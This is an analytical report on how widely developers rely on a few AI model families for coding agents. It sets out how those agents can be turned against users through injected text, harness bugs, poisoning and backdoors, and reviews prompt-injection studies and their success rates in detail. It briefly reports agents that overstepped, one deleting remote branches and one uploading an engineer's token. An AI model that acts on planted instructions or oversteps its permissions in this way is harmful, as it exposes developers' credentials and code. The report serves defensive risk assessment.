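# AI coding agents as a shared point of failure: assessing the risk of a compromised model

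## How coding agents work, and four ways one can be turned against its users

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming work. It reads and edits a software project's files, runs commands and checks the results, repeating these steps until the task is finished. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Programmers run them in a terminal, in an integrated development environment (IDE, the editor in which a programmer writes, runs and tests code), or as an unattended step in an automated build. Earlier coding assistants suggested a few lines of code for the programmer to accept, but an agent carries out the work itself, usually with the programmer's own access to the machine.

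Many of these products run on a few model families. A model family, such as Claude or GPT, is a group of models from one developer that share training data, methods or weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves). A fault in one widely used model could therefore reach many programmers at once. How likely that is, and how much damage it would do, depends on the kind of fault. The kinds are easier to tell apart once you know how an agent works.

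### One bug fix, step by step

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The model can only take in text and produce text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gathers its input, carries out its actions and asks for permission. The harness of Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program, is about 100 lines of code, while the largest commercial harnesses have around a million.

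Anthropic's developer documentation traces a small, harmless request through the loop: "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of login code. Before the model receives anything, the harness builds a prompt. In Codex, as the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it, the prompt holds general instructions, a list of available tools, the rules on permissions, a note on the current folder and, last of all, the developer's request. It also holds the contents of any instruction file, meaning a file in the repository (the project's store of code), such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent loads automatically as guidance. The bug fix then takes four turns:

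1. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and what to do with it. Here it asks to run the project's tests. Nothing has happened yet. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, runs the command and adds the output (three failures) to the prompt.
2. The model asks for the contents of auth.ts and of its test file, and the harness adds both.
3. The model asks for an edit to auth.ts and then for another run of the tests. The harness does both, and all three tests pass.
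4. The model writes a short message with no tool call in it. The harness treats that as the end of the task and shows the message to the developer.

Bolin explains that Codex sends the entire conversation back to the model at every step, so text that entered the prompt in turn 2 is still there when the model proposes the edit in turn 3. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the session can be lost at that point. Claude Code includes the contents of CLAUDE.md in every request, so instructions in that file can outlast ones the developer typed earlier in the session.

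If the harness refuses a call, it returns the refusal to the model as the result, and the model typically tries another way or reports that it could not proceed. Traditionally, the developer approves or rejects calls at a prompt on the screen, but the developer no longer always makes that decision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. The same article reports a more telling experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where Anthropic had swapped one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is wide, although the testers were not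 working on their own code and may have cared less than they would at work.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making that classifier, which is also a language model, the default reviewer in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same family as the agent it reviewed. A fault common to the family could affect both the agent and the classifier.

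### What the agent can reach

When the harness runs a command on the developer's machine, it normally does so under the developer's account, so the command has the same permissions as the developer. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* says a shell command "can do anything your user account can do". It can access the code of other projects on the same disk, stored passwords and access keys (credentials), and the network, and it can send changes to a shared repository if the developer can. Inheriting these permissions is convenient because the tests in the example may need installed packages, configuration files and perhaps a database, all of which the developer's account can already use.

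Coding agents also make it harder to tell from the record who did what. Members of the OpenID Foundation, who work on digital identity, report that some private equity firms use AI office assistants that log in to email and document systems with a partner's credentials, so the logs show the partner acting (OpenID Foundation, 2026). Similarly, when a coding agent uses a developer's access key, its actions look like the developer's to the service it connects to.

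A sandbox, usually enforced by the operating system, limits the files and network addresses that an agent's commands can use. OpenAI ships Codex with network access off and a sandbox that typically confines it to the current project. Claude Code has a sandbox, but users must turn it on, and five of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined have none built in. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* notes that the Copilot sandbox allows outbound network traffic by default. Even a strict sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox covers Codex's own command tool but not tools the user has connected from other suppliers, which must enforce their own limits. The same fault in the same model could therefore do much more damage in one product than in another.

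### Instructions and data in one stream

By turn 3 of the bug fix, the prompt contains the developer's request, the project's instruction file, two source files and the output of a command. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts the next token, even though the developer sees the parts as different kinds of thing.

Older systems had a version of this problem, and engineers have largely solved it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can now send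 the command and the text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model has no internal separation between instructions and data. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. He calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using them. He thinks the weakness may never go away entirely, and that designers should limit what a confused model can do.

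Agent developers label the parts of a prompt. In Codex, each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), and training teaches the model to give higher roles more weight. This makes injection harder, but the learned preference can fail. The labels also don't always match how much each source should be trusted. Codex gives instruction files the same "user" role as the user's own request, although in a shared project someone else may have written them.

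*Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a proposal for a safer harness, instead separates trusted from untrusted input by origin. The developer's request, the system prompt and the developer's private settings are trusted. Everything from the repository, including configuration files that any contributor can change, is untrusted, as is all command output. Because both kinds of input affect the model's output, the proposed harness treats every tool call as an untrusted request and checks it against permissions stored outside the conversation. Ordinary code in the harness can then enforce those permissions even if the model is confused.

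### Four routes to harm

Suppose the edit in turn 3 makes the tests pass but also leaves a security hole in the login code. The hole could have any of four different causes, and the developer would see the same few lines in each case.

The first way is through text the agent reads. Someone may have planted an instruction in the test file, a package's documentation or a web page. In this case, the model's weights are as its developer released them and the harness has no bug.

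A second way to turn an agent against its users is through the harness, the software around the model. A harness has bugs like any other program, and an attacker may tamper with it or its extensions. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Claude Code that let a project's configuration file run code before the developer was asked whether to trust the project. Because the flaw was in the harness, switching to a different model would not have fixed it.

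Then there is tampering with the model itself. Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Someone with access to the weights could also alter them directly. Either method can leave a backdoor, which in a model is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. (In an ordinary program a backdoor is a hidden way in, and a model with the first kind might be made to write the second.)

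Finally, the fault may lie in tendencies that the model learned without anyone intending it. Misalignment means that a model pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer and users did not intend. The cases in Anthropic's internal incident log are more mundane than a scheming machine. In one, an agent deleted remote branches of a project after misreading an instruction; in another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and distinguishes it from honest mistakes and from a model with a goal of its own. This route includes all three because they come from what the model learned, though an honest mistake is a failure of competence and not misalignment.

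NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, classifies the risks slightly differently. It sets aside ordinary software flaws because other programs have them too. It groups prompt injection with data poisoning, because both work through hostile data, and lists backdoors and harmful behaviour by "uncompromised" models separately. This grouping is sensible for studying attackers' methods, but a count of victims needs to separate prompt injection from data poisoning, because injected text affects the sessions that read it, while poisoned training data changes every copy of the model.

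Model-level compromise means a fault in the model's weights, planted or learned, that every product running the model inherits. NIST reserves "compromised" for tampering, but this report includes learned faults because a company that rents the model receives both kinds in the same way and can repair neither. Only the last two rows of the table count as model-level compromise.

| Route | Who causes it | How many users one event reaches | What repairs it |
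|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | Anyone able to write something the agent will read | Users whose agents read that text: one team, or everybody who uses a popular package | Removing the text and limiting what the agent may do; no complete fix in the model is known |
| Software around the model | The vendor by mistake, or an attacker who tampers with the harness or an extension | Users of the affected product and version, whichever model they run | A software update |
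| Tampered training data or weights | An outsider who plants training material, or an insider or intruder who can change the weights | Potentially every user of every product on that model; with a backdoor, those who meet the trigger | Withdrawing the model, then retraining or replacing it |
| The model's own learned tendencies | Nobody on purpose; they arise in training | Potentially every user, in situations that bring the tendency out | Further training or a different model, with tighter permissions meanwhile |

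The third column gives upper limits, because a fault present in every copy of a model may not cause harm in every copy, and a good sandbox can stop a bad action whatever prompted it. None of the repairs in the last column undoes what has already happened. For example, code that an agent wrote last month stays in the product after the vendor replaces the model.

The first route, injected text, can also affect many users at once. Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses, so text that works on one user's agent has a fair chance of working on another's. One poisoned page in the documentation of a popular package could redirect many agents in the same week without any change to the model. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, using attacks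 tuned against Claude Opus 4.7. With the permission checks off, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and on average 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's newest models. The comparison deserves some caution because Anthropic commissioned a test of its own models against a rival's, and the tests included browser tasks as well as text. Still, the attacks carried over to a competitor's model and hardly at all to newer models in the family they were tuned on, which is evidence against treating the model family as the natural boundary of a failure.

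### The order of the assessment

This report first measures how many developers rely on one model family. It then covers the four routes in the order of the table: text in a repository, the shared software, poisoning in training (along with tests for planted behaviour), and sabotage that nobody prompted. The next sections estimate how many users a shared failure would affect at once and examine whether a second model fails independently of the first. The final sections cover safeguards that limit a shared failure, the repair of code that a compromised model has already written, and what the evidence supports.

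## Measuring how many developers rely on one model family

Public figures on coding agents mostly count tools, such as Claude Code or GitHub Copilot, rather than the models inside them. Estimating how many developers one faulty model family could reach therefore means starting from tool counts and then working out which models the tools ran. Both steps are uncertain, and the answer depends heavily on whether you count people, projects or pieces of work.

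### Counting people

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide, run from May to July 2026. About 39% used Claude Code at work, 21% GitHub Copilot, 16% Codex and 12% Cursor. In all, 90% used some coding agent at least weekly, and 68% used one daily.

Developers could name several tools, so these shares overlap, and they add up to 110% with the three smaller products that JetBrains lists. The 39% is best read as the share of developers whom a fault in Claude Code could affect at all. It doesn't measure how much of their work goes through the tool. The share who use Claude Code more than any other AI coding tool, 31%, is a closer measure of that.

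JetBrains sells coding tools, and its customers may be more likely than other developers to answer its surveys. The company reweights the answers to correct for this, as well as for region, employment status and programming language. The survey's major advantage is that it includes people who work on private code, which the other public counts cannot cover.

### Counting marked work

Many agents leave a marker on their work. The marker may be a line in the description of a commit (a saved set of changes) that names the agent as co-author, or a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) opened from an agent's account. Anyone can count these markers in public projects on GitHub.

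One scan covered 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most heavily used packages in sixteen package registries. AI markers appeared on 0.48% of commits in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. Instruction files for coding agents were present in 6.21% of the repositories. The rate of marked commits depends strongly on the projects sampled. With the same detection method, fifteen large open-source projects had markers on 1.05% of commits in the first half of 2026, compared with 4.13% in the full set. Ten repositories supplied 40.8% of the marked commits.

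Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) has a much broader scope. By 30 November 2026, Amplifying had attributed 225.8 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to coding agents, 83% of them to Claude Code. But these units aren't equivalent across agents. Codex doesn't sign commits, so Amplifying counts its pull requests, each of which may contain several commits. Replit Agent, which builds applications from a description, saves a commit after every prompt.

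Counting projects gives a different leader, Copilot. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 established GitHub projects for agents' files, commits and pull requests. By February 2026 they had found traces of agents in 26,883 projects, including traces of Copilot in 13,890. A third of the adopting projects used more than one agent.

### Putting a number on concentration

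Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each supplier's share and adding up the squares. The result is close to 0 when many small suppliers divide the market and 1 when a single supplier has all of it. For coding agents, it is also the chance that two pieces of work picked at random came from the same tool.

In the package scan, Claude Code had 57.35% of the tool and model labels on marked commits, Copilot 27.93% and Cursor 4.44%. Another 6.53% named Claude or Anthropic without naming a tool. Treating each label as a separate supplier gives

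0.5735² + 0.2793² + 0.0444² + 0.0653² ≈ 0.41,

and the remaining labels are too small to change the result. Dividing 1 by 0.41 gives about 2.4, so this is as concentrated as a market split equally among two or three tools.

The same calculation can be applied to the other counts:

| What is counted | Largest tool and its share | Index by tool |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, by the tool they use most | Claude Code, 31% | At most about 0.2 |
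| Labels on marked commits in heavily used packages | Claude Code, 57% | 0.41 |
| All marked commits and pull requests on public GitHub | Claude Code, 83% | About 0.7 |
| Pull requests opened by agents, all time | Codex, 39% | 0.28 |
| Marked pull requests, one week in November 2026 | Claude Code, 82% | About 0.7 |

The first row is an upper limit because JetBrains gives a "most used" share only for Claude Code. No other tool can be the favourite of more people than use it, which caps Copilot at 21%, Codex at 16% and so on down the list. (This assumes that no large tool is missing from the list.)

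The fourth row is probably weak evidence, though it looks reassuring. Amplifying gives Claude Code 4.2 million pull requests in total and 1.9 million in the latest week. At that rate, the total would take little more than two weeks to accumulate, so the two figures can't be measures of the same thing. The total was also 4.2 million in Amplifying's November edition, which reported 1.6 million pull requests in a single week. Amplifying calls the total the softest number in its table.

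A gap remains between about 0.2 for people and 0.7 for public output. Some of it may come from heavy Claude Code users making many commits, and some from Claude Code signing its work by default when other tools don't. The survey is the better guide to the number of developers exposed, while output counts are more relevant to how much code a faulty model might have written.

### From tools to models

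Claude Code users normally run Claude, and Codex users normally run GPT. Copilot and Cursor users are harder to assign to one model family because both tools work with models from several companies.

The models Copilot runs by default now depend on the plan and the customer's administrator. Users on the Free and Student plans can no longer pick a model, according to GitHub's *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans* (2026). A feature called Auto picks one for each task. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) gives two Claude models and two GPT models as examples of what Auto chose from in June. Since October, users on every plan can also select Copilot Fusion, and business administrators can make it the default. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Fusion uses models from Anthropic,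 including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and from OpenAI, including the Astra and Sol versions of GPT-6. Copilot also includes Microsoft's own model family, most recently MAI Code 2, which GitHub (2026) added in November.

Fusion also makes it harder to tell which model did the work. According to GitHub (2026), one model may complete a task alone, or a cheaper model may write a draft that a stronger one replaces if the draft fails a quality check. One model may also write a draft and revise it after a second model criticises it. A single commit can therefore involve both Claude and GPT. An exposure estimate should count that commit under both, since a fault in either could affect the result, but the shares then add up to more than 100% and the index no longer works.

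Cursor's list of available models is weak evidence of which ones people use. In July 2026 Cursor published test results for models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Kimi and GLM families and for its own Composer. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% at $0.55 a task, while Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting scored 63.8% at $7.59 a task. With a price difference that large, it would be rash to assume that most Cursor work runs on Claude.

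The labels in the package scan show how much this uncertainty matters:

| Assumption about the models | Index by model family |
|---|---|
| All Claude labels grouped; Copilot and Cursor treated as families of their own | 0.49 |
| Every Copilot and Cursor commit ran on GPT | 0.53 |
| Half ran on Claude and half on GPT | 0.67 |
| Every Copilot and Cursor commit ran on Claude | 0.93 |

The last row describes something close to a single supplier, which is an extreme case but not an absurd one. Nearly all the Copilot labels in the scan came from the version of Copilot that works unattended and opens pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent model picker for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) shows that in February this agent offered four Claude models and three GPT models, and that it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 if an administrator had enabled none of them. Claude probably wrote a good part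 of that work, but the labels don't show how much. More than half of the Copilot labels came from Microsoft's own repositories, so Microsoft's choice of model could change the index a lot.

All four rows describe marked commits in public packages. It would be a mistake to apply 0.93, or even 0.67, to developers in general, because the survey found that their choice of tools varies much more.

### Undeclared use, private code and old figures

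A developer can turn off Claude Code's markers in the settings, or let an agent write the code and then commit it by hand. Robbes and colleagues found agent-marked commits in only about 65% of the projects that had visible agent configuration files. The package scan found nearly the same proportion, 228 of the 353 repositories with instruction files. Some of the projects without marked commits may have tried an agent and given it up. But among the 500 projects whose share of marked commits had fallen furthest, to zero, Robbes and colleagues found that half had added or changed an agent file after the markers disappeared. That half were probably still using agents without marking their commits.

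To allow for hidden use, Robbes and colleagues assumed that commit markers also miss about 39% of adopters among projects with no agent files. That raised their adoption estimate from 22.20% to 28.66% of projects. They call the higher figure a very rough approximation.

Public counts miss more of some tools' work than others'. Work done in Cursor's editor or with Codex in a terminal often appears under the developer's own name, and Amplifying notes that much of Copilot's business is in private company code. The counts therefore probably overstate Claude Code's share of all agent work. They may overstate Claude's share as a model by less, since some of the missing Copilot and Cursor work also runs on Claude.

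Markers can also stop working. Between Amplifying's November and December editions, the Copilot agent's weekly pull requests fell from 12,025 to 170, and those of Jules, Google's agent, fell from 23,134 to 9. Amplifying gives no cause, but a change in how GitHub labels or finds their work seems more likely than two products collapsing in the same month. Amplifying has seen a marker fail before, when a signal for Codex disappeared in November 2025 and the product briefly looked absent.

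Even a sound count goes out of date quickly. In January 2026, JetBrains found that Claude Code and Cursor were each used by 18% of developers. By the summer, Claude Code's share had more than doubled, Cursor's had fallen by a third, and Codex's had risen from 3% to 16%. An exposure assessment made in January and not updated would therefore have missed most of the present reliance on Claude.

The models behind a coding tool can change while the tool stays the same. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*, GitHub is removing ten models from Copilot between 16 November and 18 December 2026 and enabling their replacements unless an administrator has turned off that default.

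### What an organisation should count for itself

An organisation can get a much better count from its own records, because some tools record which model they used. Masseboeuf (2026), in *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default*, describes a test at the tyre maker Michelin. He sent about 700 requests through Auto and read the session logs, which name the model chosen for each message. Across the 644 logged choices, Auto used six of the eleven models that Michelin allowed. These were test requests, but the same logs could be used to count the models behind the staff's ordinary work.

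Michelin then made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for new Copilot chats. A change like this can move much of a workforce onto one model in a day, so the count should be repeated whenever a default changes.

GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* explains that Copilot users can see which model produced each response. ChangeRadar's *Cursor*, a page that tracks the product's plans, lists audit logs and an interface for tracking AI-written code under the Enterprise plan. A list of approved models is a poor substitute for such records because it may omit a model that developers are using. Masseboeuf cites GitHub's documentation that Copilot's Auto setting can fall back on GPT-5.3-Codex even where an organisation hasn't enabled it, although he never saw this happen.

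The first measure is how many developers used each model family at least once in a given week, through any tool. For example, a company might have 100 developers, of whom 50 mainly use Claude Code, 30 Copilot and 20 Codex. The index by tool is 0.38. If the logs show that 20 of the Copilot users mostly ran Claude and the other 10 mostly ran GPT, the split by family is 70 to 30 and the index rises to 0.58. If 15 of the remaining 30 also used Claude occasionally, a fault in Claude could affect 85 developers. Loss estimates should use that figure rather than the 50 suggested by tool counts alone.

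The company should then make the same count for merged changes, and again for agents that run unattended or hold credentials for live systems. Ten agents that can release software may matter more than fifty confined to a sandbox. The count should also include models that review other models' work, such as the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code. Each entry should record the exact model version and the date, because versions disappear from the menu within months and anyone who later has to find code that a faulty model wrote will need both.

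## Testing whether text in a repository can redirect the agent

An organisation that knows which models its developers use can test how those models respond to hostile text in a project. The test starts by listing what the agent reads, who can write that text, and what the agent can do after reading it.

### What the agent reads and what it can do

| Material | Who may be able to write it | How it reaches the model |
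|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Anyone whose changes the project accepts | The harness loads them automatically |
| README files and other documentation | The same contributors, and the authors of any package the project uses | The agent opens them to learn how the project works |
| Source code, comments and file names | The same people | The agent opens files as it works and sees names in folder listings |
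| Rule files and skills (ready-made instructions for a type of task) | Anyone who publishes one online | The developer downloads them |
| Issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | The agent fetches them when a developer asks it to work on one |
| Web pages and output from connected services | The owner of the page, or anyone who can post to the service | A tool returns them |

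People with no special access can post to most of these places. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a review of 78 studies, defines its weakest attacker as someone who can only post content, such as an issue, a code comment or a web page. Liu and colleagues say that publishing a skill takes a text file and a week-old GitHub account. They cite a scan by the security company Snyk, which found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 public skills.

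Two reports from July 2026 show that attackers can target a coding agent through the material it works on, but neither gives a success rate. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how text hidden in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and tracking work, could steer an agent to sensitive data that the developer had permission to see. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a clean-looking repository put a Claude Code user's machine and credentials at risk.

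The second half of the inventory lists the agent's possible actions: running commands, editing files, contacting the network and using stored credentials. It should also include actions that cause harm later. Liu and colleagues found that turning off an agent's access to the terminal didn't fully solve the problem, because the agent could still write harmful code into a file that the developer would later run.

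They also found that an agent can work out for itself how to carry out hostile instructions. In one test, the instructions were to find cloud credentials. The agent began by searching the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home folder because the full search was slow. A conventional malicious script would have made that change only if its author had anticipated the problem.

### How planted text comes to be followed

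An attack works only if the text reaches the model, the model acts on it, and the harness allows the action. The model may act on the text because it has no firm separation between instructions and data.

Ordinary project files contain genuine instructions, such as which command installs the packages or which settings the tests need, and an agent that ignored them all would do its job badly. The model has to judge which instructions serve the developer's request, and planted text succeeds when the model mistakes it for one that does.

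### AIShellJack and the rates of 2025

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement, in *Your AI, My Shell*. Their testing program, AIShellJack, has 314 payloads, each a piece of hostile text meant to get the agent to run a particular kind of command. The payloads cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods real intruders use.

The researchers put each payload into a rule file of the sort developers download, added the file to one of five open-source projects, and asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does). They then logged the commands that the agent ran. With Cursor choosing the model automatically, the attack success rate was between 66.9% and 84.1%, depending on the project. On one of the projects they also compared editors and models:

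| Model | In Cursor | In GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's automatic choice | 83.4% | Not applicable |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |

The harness made a large difference. Gemini was more vulnerable than the other named model in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so a rate measured in one product may be a poor guide to the same model's rate in another.

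The researchers measured these rates with automatic approval switched on, so no person or classifier could stop a command, and they ran each test only once. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that partly matched the intended one. When they checked a sample of 339 results by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole malicious action. Applying that share to the top rate would lower it from 84% to about 75%.

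In a smaller experiment with 20 of the payloads, the wording of the developer's request made little difference, with between 15 and 19 attacks succeeding for each of five requests. The context around the planted instruction had a much larger effect. Two versions that removed most of it succeeded zero times and once, while two that kept or reworded it succeeded 17 and 19 times. This fits the idea that the model was more likely to follow an instruction that seemed to be part of the job.

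These rates are out of date, because the researchers tested Cursor 1.2.2 and models from the first half of 2025, and developers have since trained newer models to resist such text. The experiment's design is still useful because the researchers counted commands that ran rather than alarming sentences the model wrote.

### Where in the repository the text sits

AIShellJack put its text where the agent was almost certain to see it. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) varied the text's location. The study used 100 open-source repositories, a harness called OpenCode and one model, gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. The agent's task was to explain the project, and the planted text was an instruction to run a script that only printed two markers.

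The attack success rate is the product of reachability and compliance. Reachability is the share of sessions in which the agent opened the file, and compliance is the share of those sessions in which it then ran the script.

The split shows why some projects were safer than others. The researchers scored each repository for modularity, meaning roughly how far it divides into separate, well-documented parts. With the text in the main README file, the results were:

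| Modularity | Agent opened the file | Agent then obeyed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92.1% | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| Middle | 90.1% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| High | 86.0% | 30.6% | 26.5% |

The agent opened the README at nearly the same rate in every group, so most of the difference came from how often it complied after reading it. This doesn't show that reorganising a project would protect it, because the repositories also differed in other ways. The use of configuration files predicted resistance better than any other component of the score.

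For text in source files, it mattered more whether the agent could reach it. The text succeeded 38% of the time when it was two folders below the top of the project, 24% at three folders and 8.5% at four, partly because the agent opened fewer of the deeper files. Position within a file also mattered. In a README, the agent complied with plain text 8% of the time when it was near the beginning and 2% when it was near the end, but text that imitated a system message worked best at the end, at 20%.

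That 8% is hard to reconcile with the compliance rates in the table, which were also measured with text near the top of a README. The position test used only ten of the repositories, which may explain some of the gap. The comparisons within each experiment are more reliable than the absolute rates, but all the results come from a single open-weight model.

Day and colleagues also tested a defence, an AGENTS.md file that told the agent not to run scripts found in the repository. It reduced the attack's success rate from 25.7% to 10.2%. The file is easy to add, but about one session in ten was still compromised. A project that already contains security warnings will also look safer in testing than the same project without them, so the researchers recommend reporting results both with and without the warnings. They also advise committing the planted files to the project's history before the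 agent starts, because the agent may otherwise notice them in a list of recent changes.

### What the developer asks the agent to do

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attack fixed and varied the request. They ran 1,920 trials on 20 repositories, mainly using Codex with GPT-5.4 and with every action allowed. Each repository contained code that would send a secret to the researchers' server, and an attack succeeded if the secret arrived.

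When the developer asked the agent to run the project's tests, 45.5% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 24.9% for installing and building the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug.

Differences in how often the agent warned the user may explain the gap. It gave a warning in only 8.2% of the test-running trials, compared with 30.9% of the installation trials. Exposure doesn't explain the gap, because the agent read the poisoned file in 72% of the test-running trials and 86% of the installation trials. In one project, the agent inspected a configuration file during installation and spotted the suspicious code. When asked to run that project's tests, it treated the poisoned test file as a tool to use and continued with the task.

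Unlike AIShellJack, this experiment planted code that didn't have to persuade the model of anything. A developer who typed the test command by hand would have lost the secret too. The result is therefore better evidence about whether an agent notices danger while doing what its user asked than about whether text can change its aims. This difference also explains why the user's request mattered much more here than in AIShellJack, where the agent read the hostile rule file whatever the developer wanted.

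Security instructions helped less here than in Day and colleagues' study. The instructions made the agent warn users more often but didn't significantly reduce the number of successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. An agent can easily apply a rule against running unknown scripts to a stray instruction in a README, but doing so is much harder when the user has asked it to run the tests and one of those tests is the harmful code.

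Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other products. Running tests was the riskiest request in all of them, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant overall. Both the harness and the model changed between products, so the comparison can't show which of them explains the difference in resistance.

### How to read an attack success rate

Suppose hostile text in a popular repository has a 1% chance of compromising an agent each time one reads it. If 10,000 developers open the repository and each developer's agent reads the text once, the expected number of compromises is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If only half the agents open the file containing the text, the expected number is 50.

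A company may want to know something else: the chance that it suffers at least one compromise. If its agents meet the text 100 times, and each encounter is independent of the others, the chance is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An attack success rate that seems negligible for one session can therefore be a serious risk for an organisation that runs many sessions, and it will almost certainly produce victims across a whole user base.

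Repeated attempts are rarely independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single attempt to attack that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases after ten tries and 99% after a hundred, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some situations are easy to attack and others very hard, so repeating an attempt in a hard one adds little. Dependence between attempts changes the chance of at least one victim but not the expected number of victims.

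The number of attempts is only one of the conditions behind a published rate. Claude Opus 5 shows how much the others matter. The following figures all come from two Anthropic system cards (the reports that a developer publishes with a new model), issued in July and September 2026:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, July set, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Fixed attacks, July set, success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
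| Fixed attacks, September set, one attempt | 0.4% |
| Fixed attacks, September set, success within 15 attempts | 4.8% |
| Trained attacker, coding, share of attempts | 2.68% |
| Trained attacker, coding, scenarios broken at least once | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger trained attacker, coding, share of attempts | 90.93% |
| Stronger trained attacker with an extra filter, share of attempts | 18.21% |
| Stronger trained attacker with an extra filter, scenarios broken at least once | 40 of 40 |

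Someone could quote 0.2% or 91% for the same model and be accurate both times.

The fixed attacks come from public contests in which people tried to hijack agents. Gray Swan kept those that worked on several models and ran them against other models. A fixed set measures how well a model resists attacks that nobody has tailored to it, but the set becomes less useful as developers train against similar examples.

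The trained attacker is a Gray Swan program called Shade, which improves its attacks through practice. It gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. According to Anthropic's September card, Gray Swan trained the older version on those same scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones, so it was less adaptive than it sounds. The stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks, but it also practised on the test scenarios.

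Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. That objection is fair for a company with an unusual private configuration, but weaker for a popular agent with default settings, because an attacker can buy the same product and see how it behaves without alerting any of its users.

The final distinction is between the bare model and the full product. The extra filter in the table is a set of probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. They reduced the stronger attacker's success rate from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The probes helped other models less. For Claude Sonnet 5, the attack success rate fell only from 19.5% to 15.8%.

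The coding tests did not include the classifier that reviews commands in Claude Code. Anthropic used that classifier together with the probes in a separate set of browser tasks, and no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3% of scenarios, and browser tasks are weak evidence about builds that run a project's own code.

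### How current models compare

Success rates for the fixed attacks differ widely between companies' models. In Anthropic's July card, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 20.0% for Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5, and the lowest rate for a model from a company other than Anthropic was 16.5%, for Muse Spark. In the example of 10,000 developers, the single-attempt rates would mean about 310 compromises with Sol and 20 with Opus 5.

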